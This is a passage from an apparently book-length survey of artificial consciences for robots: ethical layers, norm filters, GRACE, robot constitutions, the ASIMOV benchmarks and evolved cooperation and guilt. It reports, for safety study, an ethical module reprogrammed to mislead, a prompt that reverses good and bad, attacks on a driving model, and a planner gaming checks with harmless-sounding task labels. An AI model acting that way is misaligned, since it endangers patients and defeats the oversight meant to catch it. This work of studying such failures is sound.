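The robot ran the same code in all four experiments. In the first, with no orders and nobody at risk, it abandoned its original destination because the place was dangerous. In the second, the human ordered it to go to the dangerous place, and it went. In the third, the human walked towards the danger, and the robot blocked the way, which brought the robot closer to the danger. In the fourth, the human had also ordered the robot to go elsewhere. The robot first stopped the human and then carried out the order.

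To rank the options, the layer converted the human's predicted final distance from the danger, d metres, into a safety value:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The safety value is 0.5 at 25 centimetres and passes 0.75 at about 36. When an option would have left the human at 0.75 or below, the layer ranked it only by her safety, not by her orders or the robot's safety. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the shape of the curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour. That is harmless in a laboratory, but on a hospital ward the same numbers would determine when a robot may physically stop a patient who has told it not to.

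The layer also needs a model of the human. In this model, the human walks straight to her goal, which the robot infers from the direction she faces, and she stops when the robot comes within half a metre. The second NAO behaved this way because the researchers had programmed it to. A real person might look at her phone while walking, or step around the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that modelling people may be the most challenging part of the design, but argue that the model only has to be good enough for the robot's limited job.

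### Turning the module against people

A robot that predicts what will help someone can use the same predictions to hurt her. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had a NAO robot with an ethical layer help its partner, another NAO, in a game. The helper pointed out the right choice whenever its partner headed for the wrong one. A trivial change to the program made the helper compete with its partner. Another made it mislead the partner into losing, even though the helper gained nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming depend on the same abilities.

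Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, and about users or technicians who change a robot's ethical settings. Their greatest concern is hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Manufacturers could encrypt the ethical rules, or make the robot confirm them with a secure server and run without the rules if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that, even with strong governance, the danger raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots at all. In an earlier version with the same title, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had still advocated ethical robots, provided that regulation and law prevented their misuse.

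The later conclusion is more convincing for some modules than for others. A consequence engine can choose actions and predict how people will respond, so an attacker who corrupts it gains a robot that seeks out harm. Removing a shield leaves a robot that may be dangerous but has no new means of finding victims. A corrupted shield could forbid braking, but engineers might still prefer a module that can only veto actions, even though it would not make the robot help the person near the hole.

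Putting all of a robot's ethics in one short, readable program makes them easier to inspect, but also easier to attack. Caution spread over the weights of an evolved network would be harder to reverse on purpose, though an inspector would also have more trouble finding it.

### Adding up deviations over time

A care robot does nothing wrong by reminding a patient once to take her tablets, but reminding her twenty times is pestering. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) argues that governors and consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a filter that would regulate a whole course of behaviour.

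For each norm, the designers write a function φ that is zero or positive when the robot keeps the norm and negative when it breaks it, by an amount that reflects how badly. At each step the robot's deviation is

D = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the weight of norm i. Keeping one norm especially well does not make up for breaking another, because the formula counts only the violations. The filter then replaces the controller's proposal u₀ with the action u that minimises

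(distance from u to u₀)² + ηD(u)

so that it changes the proposal no more than it has to. The number η sets how strongly the norms count.

What Batzorig and colleagues call mechanical guilt is the running total of the deviations:

G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T

Here γ is a discount factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. Guilt in this sense is only a number that supervisors can monitor while the robot works.

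The filter can fail to enforce a norm if the controller proposes a more extreme action, which matters for evolved and learned controllers. Suppose the norm is a speed limit of 1 metre a second near patients, with a weight of 1, and η is 2. If the controller proposes 2 metres a second, the filter reduces it to 1. If it proposes 3, the filter reduces it only to 2, because any slower speed departs too far from the proposal. Selection for fast deliveries would then favour controllers that propose higher speeds. Designers who know about this problem can prevent it by setting η high enough for the fastest speed the motors allow. If that speed is 3 metres a second, an η of 4 is high enough.

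The guilt signal gives later deviations less weight when γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the total at the start but less than 0.00003 a hundred steps later. This discounting suits a plan, because the distant future is uncertain, but a supervisor who watches the total would miss almost everything the robot did after its first minutes. Setting γ to 1 solves this, but the total would still not reveal the problem with the reminders. If each reminder is acceptable by itself, each has a deviation of zero, and twenty of them still add up to zero. The designers would have to write a norm that takes account of earlier reminders, and a governor with the same information could also block the twentieth.

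Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter only in small simulations. In one, an agent drifted out of its permitted region without the filter but stayed inside with it. In another, four agents crossed a shared space to reach separate goals, over 200 episodes. Without a filter, near-collisions occurred in 18.7 per cent of time steps. A filter with norms only for individual agents reduced this to just 17.9 per cent. Adding norms about the distance between agents reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and adding a term against deadlock reduced it to 2.4 per cent. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

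Other parts of the proposal exist only as definitions. One is an extra penalty that makes the robot more cautious when it can't tell whether an action is acceptable. Another is "resonant dependability", a lasting mutual trust between people and machines, which the robot is supposed to reach as its expected guilt tends to zero over time. But the guilt total can never fall, so it can tend to zero only if it was always zero. By this definition, a single violation would permanently rule out trust. Batzorig and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on physical robots or compared it with shields and governors, but they name both as their next priority.

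### Reasons instead of numbers

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) also separate ethics from the task in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, but they want the ethical part to use reasons that people can read and dispute. GRACE has three modules. The moral module works out which types of action are permissible, such as "report the risk". The decision-making module, which contains the original controller, selects a specific action of a permitted type. The guard checks that the action is of that type and blocks it if it isn't. Jahn and colleagues say the original controller can have almost any design. Where the rules are simple enough, the guard may amount to a shield.

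The moral module stores each reason as a link between a fact and a type of action. It also ranks the reasons for cases where they conflict. A moral advisor outside the system, either a person or a committee, can correct the module by describing what it should have done in a particular case and why.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy program, though they don't recommend hurrying such programs into use. The program starts with a reason to protect private data and a higher-ranked reason to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Because his location is private, the moral module directs the program to protect it, and the program does nothing. The advisor objects that the program should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the module adds this as a reason that outranks privacy. The next time, the patient also asks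 the program not to intervene. The reasons to report the risk and to respect his wish aren't ranked against each other, so the moral module passes both options to the decision-making module. If that module chooses to report the risk by telephone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

The great advantage over a weighted sum is that anyone who disagrees with the program can find the reason responsible and argue about it. Mechanical conscience would settle the same conflict by comparing two numbers, and a patient's family would learn nothing from hearing that 0.3 had exceeded 0.2. (A robot constitution also puts its principles in words, but a language or vision model applies them.)

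The example also shows two difficulties. First, the advisor corrected the program only after it had failed a patient, so developers would need to work through many such cases before anyone relied on it. Second, when the reasons have no ranking, the choice goes back to the controller, which nobody can interpret and whose purpose is to complete the task. Jahn and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the controller may be good at estimating the risk. But whether to override the patient's wish is the hardest moral question in the example, and the separation was supposed to keep such questions out of the controller. Sending unranked conflicts to a person would fit the design better whenever there is time.

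Two proof-of-concept programs apply GRACE, one to reinforcement learning and one to language models. The full system is still in development, and Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how much it slows an agent down, how reliably it follows its norms, or how well it learns from real human advisors.

### Where such modules fail

All these modules depend on what their sensors and models represent. Winfield's robot A got its positions from overhead cameras and its knowledge of the arena from a preprogrammed map, so it could not respond to changes in its surroundings, such as a second hole. In Batzorig's simulation, the filter barely reduced near-collisions until the researchers added a norm about distance. If a module shares the controller's camera, neither can detect a child whom the camera misses, so giving the module its own sensors would help.

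The controller can adapt to the module, which stays fixed. When Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot's gripper, the robot evolved a way to force it open. A controller that evolves alongside a module that blocks physical contact might similarly come to clear a corridor by driving straight at people and stopping just short of them. Engineers could prevent such adaptation by adding the module only after training, but the controller would then face interruptions it never learned to handle. The run-time check in *SAGE* lowered task success for this reason or a similar one, until the researchers changed the training.

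Simulation also takes time. Robot A's engine ran twice a second and the humanoids' ethical layer about once a second. This was enough for robots that moved a few centimetres a second, but a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 70 centimetres in half a second. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and with the same computer a twenty-second forecast would have left A with 15 actions to consider instead of 30. Faster computers help, although realistic models of people will use some of the extra computing power. A shield can respond faster because the algorithm does most of the calculation beforehand. Engineers can also combine the two approaches, as Winfield and colleagues did when they left A's ordinary infrared collision avoidance running underneath the engine.

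A cautious module will sometimes block harmless acts. If it checks ten actions a second and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it interrupts the robot 36 times an hour, and the staff may well switch the module off. Blocking is also not always safe. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey covering 48 ethical machines, that deciding not to act has a moral dimension too. In Winfield's table, the human falls into the hole if the robot stands still. Arkin's drone can nearly always hold its fire, but a care robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed can't simply stop. Its module needs a safe way to finish or reverse the lift from every point, which somebody has to work out in advance.

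## Written principles for robots run by language and vision models

A governor or a shield enforces rules that an engineer has translated into code. Translating a rule like "don't hand a knife to a toddler" is hard because the program needs definitions of a knife, a toddler and a handover. Many newer robots run on models trained on ordinary language, so their developers can write the rule as a sentence. They call a list of such sentences a robot constitution.

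### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose the woman with the heart tablets asks a robot for a glass of water. A vision-language-action model receives her request as text and the latest images from the robot's cameras. It splits the text into words and parts of words and the images into small patches, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and runs them through one network. The network outputs instructions for a short movement, such as how far to shift and turn the hand and whether to close the fingers. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the glass is on her table. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, encoded movements in the same kind of symbols as words, so what it had learned from the web about glasses and tables could help it handle them.

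A network that outputs only movements can't explain that a request is dangerous, so developers often add a model that answers in text. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes one such pair, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps of a task, passes them to the vision-language-action model and tracks progress. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the reasoning model builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and outputs only text.

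Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists said in 2009 they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A developer can now paste the laws into the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers.

### The first robot constitution

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of written principles for such robots in *AutoRT* because their robots proposed their own tasks. To collect training data, 53 robots in four office buildings made 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months. Each person supervised three to five mobile robots.

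A robot drove up to something like a desk or a kitchen counter. A vision-language model described the scene and listed five objects in it. A language model received this description and the constitution, then proposed tasks. Given the constitution again in a second prompt, the language model had to assign each task a method or reject it with a reason. The methods were a simple picking program, RT-2, and a person with a remote control. The robot then attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random. Rejecting a task did little to hold up the robot because there were usually others on the list.

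The constitution began with three rules adapted from Asimov. Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about harm through inaction because their robots could do so little. They also ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience, since people might ask for things that would damage it. Further rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and tasks that required two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book. A robot following these rules would have no duty to keep somebody from walking into a hole. It also couldn't care for patients, because that involves people.

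In 64 ordinary scenes the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which the researchers judged 31 unsafe or impossible. The second prompt filtered out 17 of these (55 per cent), along with 28 of the 228 suitable tasks. The other 14 unsuitable tasks were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused them.

Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and prompted the language model to suggest harmful tasks, such as walking into someone. Only 13 of the 49 proposals were safe and feasible. The model rejected 4 of the 36 unsuitable tasks when the second prompt left out the constitution, and 34 when it was included. Even when both prompts contained the constitution, 5 of the 30 tasks the model accepted were unsuitable, and Ahn and colleagues concluded that people still had to supervise the robots.

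### Building the ASIMOV benchmark

AutoRT's rules fit on a page because its robots did little. A household robot must avoid putting a soft toy on a hot stove, serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and many other hazards that people writing rules would not think to list. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generated both test questions and rules automatically.

They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then invented several contexts for the picture and wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled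 robots safer* makes the same point about context and argues that work on chatbot safety has mostly neglected it.

A second set of questions came from injury reports. About 100 American hospitals contribute to a national database, and Sermanet and colleagues used a language model to turn its 338,265 cases from 2023 into scenarios. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped a hallway and must decide whether to put out warning signs. A third set contains dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The researchers also took some photographs themselves so that the answer would depend on the picture. For example, "place paper under this" and "place finger under this" could both be harmless, depending on what "this" is.

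These make up the ASIMOV benchmark. People supplied 1,140 labels for the questions used in testing, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match these labels.

### Generating and amending the rules

Whenever the model generated a dangerous scene, it also wrote a rule against the danger, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Sermanet and colleagues assembled constitutions from these rules in several ways. The best way was to go through a long list of rules and add each one only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict.

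They then had a language model amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and writing an amendment to deal with it. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

Some generated rules were odd, such as one against touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule would severely limit most robots but might suit certain hospitals. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use, and they don't recommend a universal one. Whose values a constitution should contain is a separate question.

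To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked whether each instruction violated it. To imitate a model that an attacker had corrupted, they repeated every test with an added prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still keeping strictly to its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
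| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Generated from science fiction, 32 lines | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Generated from images, 128 lines | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a top result of 84.3 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for no constitution. Most of the difference comes from the reversed prompt. Without a constitution, the model also had to answer a different question, whether the instruction was desirable, which is much easier to reverse. With the normal prompt, the best generated constitution added only about four points. They picked the best of 339 constitutions using the same questions that produced its score, which inflates that score somewhat.

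When the prompt reverses the model's values, a short rule about being a good person fails because it leaves the model to work out what goodness requires. A rule like "do not exit the fenced area" still works because the model can apply it without any view about goodness. But few hospital managers would read the 128-line constitution, which has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. The 32-line version scored only two points lower with about 12,500 characters.

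Amendment didn't always help. Five rounds of it raised one generated constitution's average from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

### Newer versions of the benchmark

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos of developing dangers and questions about the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much force it may use. Leading models did worse with images and video than with text, and had trouble keeping to the body's limits. Small models and those with less time to compute typically did worse. A robot near a patient may have to rely on such models, because it has to react quickly, perhaps without an internet connection.

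Google DeepMind followed this in July 2026 with ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model while it directs another model. Parada says it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's tools, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. She describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and in tests with people nearby, though this is the developer's assessment of its own product. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient" because passing it doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site.

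Other researchers test whether models refuse dangerous orders. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of these tests, including SafeAgentBench from 2024, which contains 450 hazardous household tasks in a simulator. With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious of nine agents refused only 10 per cent of the detailed hazardous tasks. In a 2025 test with 1,350 hazardous tasks, some models that were good at perceiving the scene refused almost none of them, so recognising a hazard evidently didn't ensure that a model would refuse to create it.

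These results come from older models. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gives six newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, control of a pair of robot arms and measures how often they refuse unsafe instructions. It uses only four instructions, so it can detect large differences between the models but can't show how they would handle the variety of situations in a real home.

### Layers of protection

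Developers use other safeguards alongside the constitution. *From bits to atoms* (2026) traces how robot safety began with guarding against broken parts in industrial robots, then expanded to limiting force when robots began to work beside people, and later to preventing bad decisions by robots in open surroundings. A modern robot needs all three kinds of protection.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The semantic layer judges what an action would mean, such as whether it would put a toy on a stove. The physical layer limits force and motion, and the operational layer consists of procedures for the people in charge. AutoRT already had all of these. Its robots paused when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and staff removed dangerous objects beforehand. Somebody had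 to keep every robot in sight, unless its workspace was fenced off, and could stop it with a physical button. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, explain why a single safety layer isn't enough. They imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots make beds and bring residents water for their pills. A robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If a second layer catches 99 per cent of mistakes and fails independently of the first, one mistake a day gets through. If both layers depend on the same camera and its failure caused the mistakes, all 100 might get through.

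The layers in Google DeepMind's robots are not fully independent. Parada writes that the reasoning model can detect people nearby and safely stop the robot if someone comes too close. This physical stop depends on how a model interprets the camera images. Google DeepMind has warned that an earlier version of this feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The company also tells users not to use Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, and gives healthcare as an example. The robot that brings heart tablets would therefore not be a permitted use. The restriction is honest, and it also moves responsibility to whoever ignores it.

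### From a right answer to a safe movement

A benchmark question that asks whether an instruction is undesirable directs the model's attention to the danger, but nobody asks the robot that question on a ward. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many household risks arise while a robot is following harmless instructions. If somebody leaves a tea towel by the burner while a robot is heating soup, refusing the instruction would have been pointless, and stopping could leave the burner on. The robot has to notice the towel, move it and carry on. In a 2025 benchmark with 161 such household scenarios, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but reduced how many tasks they completed.

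Dangerous instructions are also much rarer on a ward than in a benchmark. Suppose one instruction in a thousand is harmful, and a model misjudges 12 per cent of harmful and harmless instructions alike. Out of every 1,000 instructions, it would block about 120 harmless ones and still have a 12 per cent chance of letting the harmful one through.

Because the model judges only the instruction, it may rightly approve fetching a glass of water, and the robot may still knock over a lamp on the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews a test of simulated robot controllers that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks. Between 18 and 28 per cent of their attempts were unsafe. For example, the robot put a pot on the burner as instructed but hit something else on the way. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful attempts broke at least one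 safety rule.

The same review describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about the obstacles in its way and then ignored them in its plans. In another evaluation, a leading model controlled a robot's gripper directly, and the researchers halted the tests on the real robot after unsafe actions damaged it. A good score on written questions is therefore evidence that a model can identify a danger in a description, but someone has to watch the robot move to find out whether it avoids that danger.

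### A model that judges its own plan

In AutoRT, a language model both proposed the tasks and judged them. This still meets the working definition of an artificial conscience, which doesn't require a separate judge, since people also use their conscience to judge their own plans.

The adversarial test suggests that a model can judge its own proposals, since the constitution led it to reject nearly all the harmful tasks. But the proposals and the verdicts relied on the same description of the scene. If the description left out a child behind the counter, the model could not consider her at either stage. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in perception can spread through the system.

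Sermanet and colleagues tested whether a second model could catch dangerous commands. They used seven situations in which attackers had manipulated a model driving a car into giving a dangerous command, such as ignoring a stop sign. The second model received the camera images and judged each command. With the better constitutions it judged all seven correctly, but it did equally well with no constitution when the prompt told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to compare constitutions, but they suggest that a second model helps even without one. The researchers also propose a "safety brain", a protected module that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. It would resemble an ethical governor with a model interpreting the rules, but so far they have built only secondary checks like this one.

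A written constitution, like a governor, stays the same while the controller changes. But mutation and training can alter the model that interprets it, so the same sentence may produce a different verdict after an update. If developers rewarded the planning model for tasks that passed the check, training could favour harmless-sounding descriptions. For example, a task that would fail as "take away her walking frame" might pass as "tidy the bedroom".

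In the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues that safety should not depend on the AI model being right, and calls for a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These would protect the woman from a swinging arm even if every model in the robot failed, but they would not stop the robot from crushing a tablet into her yoghurt in the kitchen, where it touches nobody and uses little force. Only a layer that judges what an action means could prevent that, so her right to refuse the tablet would depend on the part of the robot that is hardest to make independent of the model.

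## Whether a conscience could evolve or be learned

In every design described so far, people supply the standard, whether as a penalty, a module or a written principle. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, argued in 2000 that machines would eventually develop consciences without such help, though he thought it unwise to wait for that. Researchers have since evolved sharing, helping and a simple kind of guilt in simulations, so parts of his argument can be checked.

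### Hall's theory of moral codes

Hall compares morality to language. Children are born ready to learn a grammar and pick up whichever one they hear. He thinks people similarly inherit a readiness to learn moral rules and absorb those of their culture. The rules matter because they make people act against their own interest or common sense. For example, when the families of a village graze their cows on shared land, each family gains by adding a cow, but if they all do it they ruin the pasture. A taboo on extra cows preserves the pasture, though each family gives up a small gain.

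Hall supposes that moral rules could start out almost at random. Groups with useful rules grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, and their rules spread. Over generations, a code can come to address long-term effects that no member of the group understands, so Hall writes that "the codes are smarter than the people are". He also thinks his theory requires right and wrong to feel deeper than custom, because a rule that people could easily talk themselves out of would not last long enough to spread.

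Robot designs also vary and spread by copying, much faster than animals breed. Hall sees a large niche for nearly autonomous machines whose moral sense coordinates what they do, so he expects machines with consciences to appear and thrive in the long run. But this kind of selection works through the failure of whole societies. He predicts many societies of AIs, most of which will die off because their poor early ethics lead them to waste time fighting one another. Sound moral behaviour would accumulate only after many of these civilisations had risen and fallen. "Personally I don't want to wait," he writes, and concludes that people should build the conscience in.

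Hall objects only to how long evolution would take, but people would also have to live alongside the failures. His argument also requires many separate societies that compete and copy one another, which a fleet of hospital robots under one operator would not provide. He ran no experiments. The evidence comes from work on the narrower question of when selection produces machines that give something up for others.

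### Robots that share food

Floreano and Keller distinguish cooperation, which benefits both the helper and the recipient, from altruism, in which the helper loses. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that altruism should spread when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipients, both measured in fitness. Relatedness, r, is how much more genetically alike the helper and recipients are than individuals drawn at random from the population. It is 1 for clones and 0 for strangers. An act that leaves the helper with fewer offspring can still spread the helper's genes if enough of the benefit goes to others who carry the same genes.

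Biologists can rarely measure b and c in animals. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) chose both values in a physics simulation of Alice robots, each about the size of a large sugar lump. Eight robots shared an arena 50 centimetres square with eight food items, which they had to push to a white wall. Each robot's controller was a network with 33 weights and three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or gave it to the group. A robot earned c points for an item if it kept the reward. If it gave the reward away, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally.

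Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and evolved 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations. Every population had 200 groups of eight and ran for 500 generations. Suppose a kept item is worth 3 points and a shared one 4, so that c/b is 0.75. Hamilton's rule then gives a different prediction for each kind of group:

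| Group of eight | r | rb | c | Sharing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0 | 0 | 3 | Close to none |
| Three clones, three clones of another robot, two of a third | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | Little |
| Seven clones and one other | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | About half on average, varying widely |
| Eight clones | 1 | 4 | 3 | Nearly all |

In the group of eight clones, a robot that keeps an item adds 3 points to one copy of its weights. If it shares the item, the other seven copies gain 4/7 of a point each, 4 points in all, so weights that lead to sharing leave more descendants. Among unrelated robots, the 4 points go to competing weights, and sharing dies out. When rb equals c, selection favors neither keeping nor sharing, and the level of sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others.

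At every ratio, sharing rose when r exceeded c/b and fell when r was lower, as predicted. The rule held even though Hamilton had assumed that genes have small, separate effects, which was not true of these networks. In nearly 60 per cent of the cases that Waibel and colleagues checked, the effect of one mutation depended on whether another was present. The experiment did favour the rule in one respect, because a shared item was worth the same however many others were shared, which is seldom true in nature. The robots also needed only one output to change to become generous, whereas most help that a person might want from a robot takes more skill.

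The result is a problem for robots that evolve at work, because a manufacturer will often install the same controller in a whole fleet, which makes the robots clones. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots that exchange what they have learned can also give up some of their own chances of survival to help the robots they exchange it with. People share none of the robots' weights, so by Hamilton's rule alone, such a fleet could evolve to be very generous to its own members but not at all generous to patients.

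### Players that can read one another

Restraint need not depend on relatedness, because strangers can also gain by cooperating. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, each of two players can cooperate, which loses them 1 point and gives the other player 2, or defect, which changes neither score. Each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating.

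The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs to play this game in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His players could examine one another's programs before moving. A conditional cooperator cooperates only with players whose programs will cooperate with it, so defectors cannot exploit it. It scores 1 against its own kind, while a defector scores 0 against another defector. Danielson argued that a purely self-interested designer would therefore have reason to build a player with a moral constraint.

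Another of Danielson's players, the reciprocal cooperator, did better than the conditional cooperator. It cooperates only when it must to get cooperation in return. Against a player that cooperates with everyone, it defects and scores 2, while the conditional cooperator scores 1. Danielson was willing to call this player moral, which is hard to accept because it succeeds by taking advantage of anyone who is harmless. A patient who will never retaliate against a robot is in the same position as the player that cooperates with everyone.

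### Simulated guilt

Real robots can seldom read one another's programs, but they may meet repeatedly. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether guilt could stabilise cooperation under these conditions. In their model, each player has a counter that rises by one whenever it does something it treats as wrong. When the counter reaches the player's threshold, the player punishes itself by deducting a guilt cost, γ, from its payoff. Some players then start to cooperate, while others punish themselves but keep defecting. A third kind has an infinite threshold and so never feels guilty.

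Pereira and colleagues first made players feel guilty about every defection, whatever the other player had done. In the simulations, guiltless defectors always took over. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, a guilt-prone player facing a guiltless defector defects once, loses γ and then cooperates nine times, ending with −9 − γ while the defector gains 18.

In the second version, a player feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. Against a guiltless defector it now simply keeps defecting and loses nothing. Two guilty players both defect in the first round, pay γ and cooperate for the other nine, so each ends with 9 − γ. Guilt can then hold its own against both kinds of defector when

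c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where Ω is the number of rounds, and c and b are now the cost and benefit of cooperating. With ten rounds, c = 1 and b = 2, γ has to lie between 1 and 9. Above 9, guilt costs more than nine rounds of cooperation can earn back. Below 1, a player does better to go on defecting and pay for the guilt each time, because the guilt costs less than cooperating would.

This condition comes from comparing strategies in pairs. When all the strategies competed in a population of 100, where players tended to copy those who scored higher, repentant players were the most common only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5. With a benefit of 4 instead of 2, the range widened to between about 1 and 5. The range is narrower than in the pairwise comparison partly because a high guilt penalty lets plain cooperators, who never incur it, replace the guilty players, and defectors then exploit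 the plain cooperators. Guilt also does less good when it comes late. If a player feels guilty only after its sixth offence, four rounds of cooperation remain, and the pairwise upper limit on γ falls from 9 to 4.

Checking whether somebody else feels guilty takes effort, so Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) gave it a further cost in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, which has a 2025 journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. With the same payoffs and γ at 1.1, this cost has to stay below about 0.7 for guilt to hold its own against guiltless defectors. When everyone could meet everyone, the population tended to cycle. Players who didn't check replaced those who did, guiltless defectors replaced the players who didn't check, and players who checked then came back.

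Guilt survived over a much wider range of costs when players had fixed neighbours, because guilty players formed clusters that shielded them from defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this with 900 players on a grid, each with four neighbours, and 1,000 players in a network where a few had very many links. Even the low-cost kind of guilt, which players feel regardless of what others feel, could persist. Whether guilt evolves in a group of robots may therefore depend on which robots work together.

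### When help takes skill

In these models a single mutation can turn a selfish player into a fully repentant one, without specifying how a body would carry out the behavior. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of wheeled robots that had to do the foraging and any helping themselves. When a robot occasionally got stuck, its partner could free it five times faster by coming close and waiting, but lost feeding time.

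Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help about four times as often as they would have by chance. Unrelated robots evolved to avoid each other and helped at about a seventh of the chance rate. André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an input that recorded how often their partner had helped them before. They ran ten populations for 2,000 generations, and robots did not evolve to return favours in any of them.

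The networks were capable of reciprocity. When the researchers rewarded helping a helpful partner and penalised helping an unhelpful one, they bred an efficient reciprocator. When they kept adding a few of these reciprocators to populations evolving without the special reward, reciprocity lasted in all 15 runs. So reciprocity could persist once it existed, but ordinary selection could not produce it. The closest reciprocator they found differed from the selfish robot in 15 of its 182 weights, and the first changes towards it were harmful. Some robots with a few of the right mutations were so drawn to their partners that they neglected to feed, and others collided with their partners and couldn't get away.

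This result counts against Hall's prediction that consciences will arise unaided, at least for any restraint that requires many coordinated changes and benefits an individual only once others have it too. It supports his advice, because people deliberately bred the behaviour in 1,500 generations after evolution had failed to produce it by itself in 2,000. However, the evidence comes from only one experimental set-up, and reciprocity has evolved in some animals.

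### From cooperation to conscience

Even where cooperation evolves, researchers must still show that it amounts to a conscience. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), another study of guilt in evolutionary games, points out that such models contain players, strategies and payoffs but nothing that represents an emotion. We can still use them to study human guilt, because we know that guilt causes people to make amends. If selection favours making amends, it should favour guilt as well. We know of no such link in robots, where a controller could evolve to make amends through any arrangement of weights that produced the right movements.

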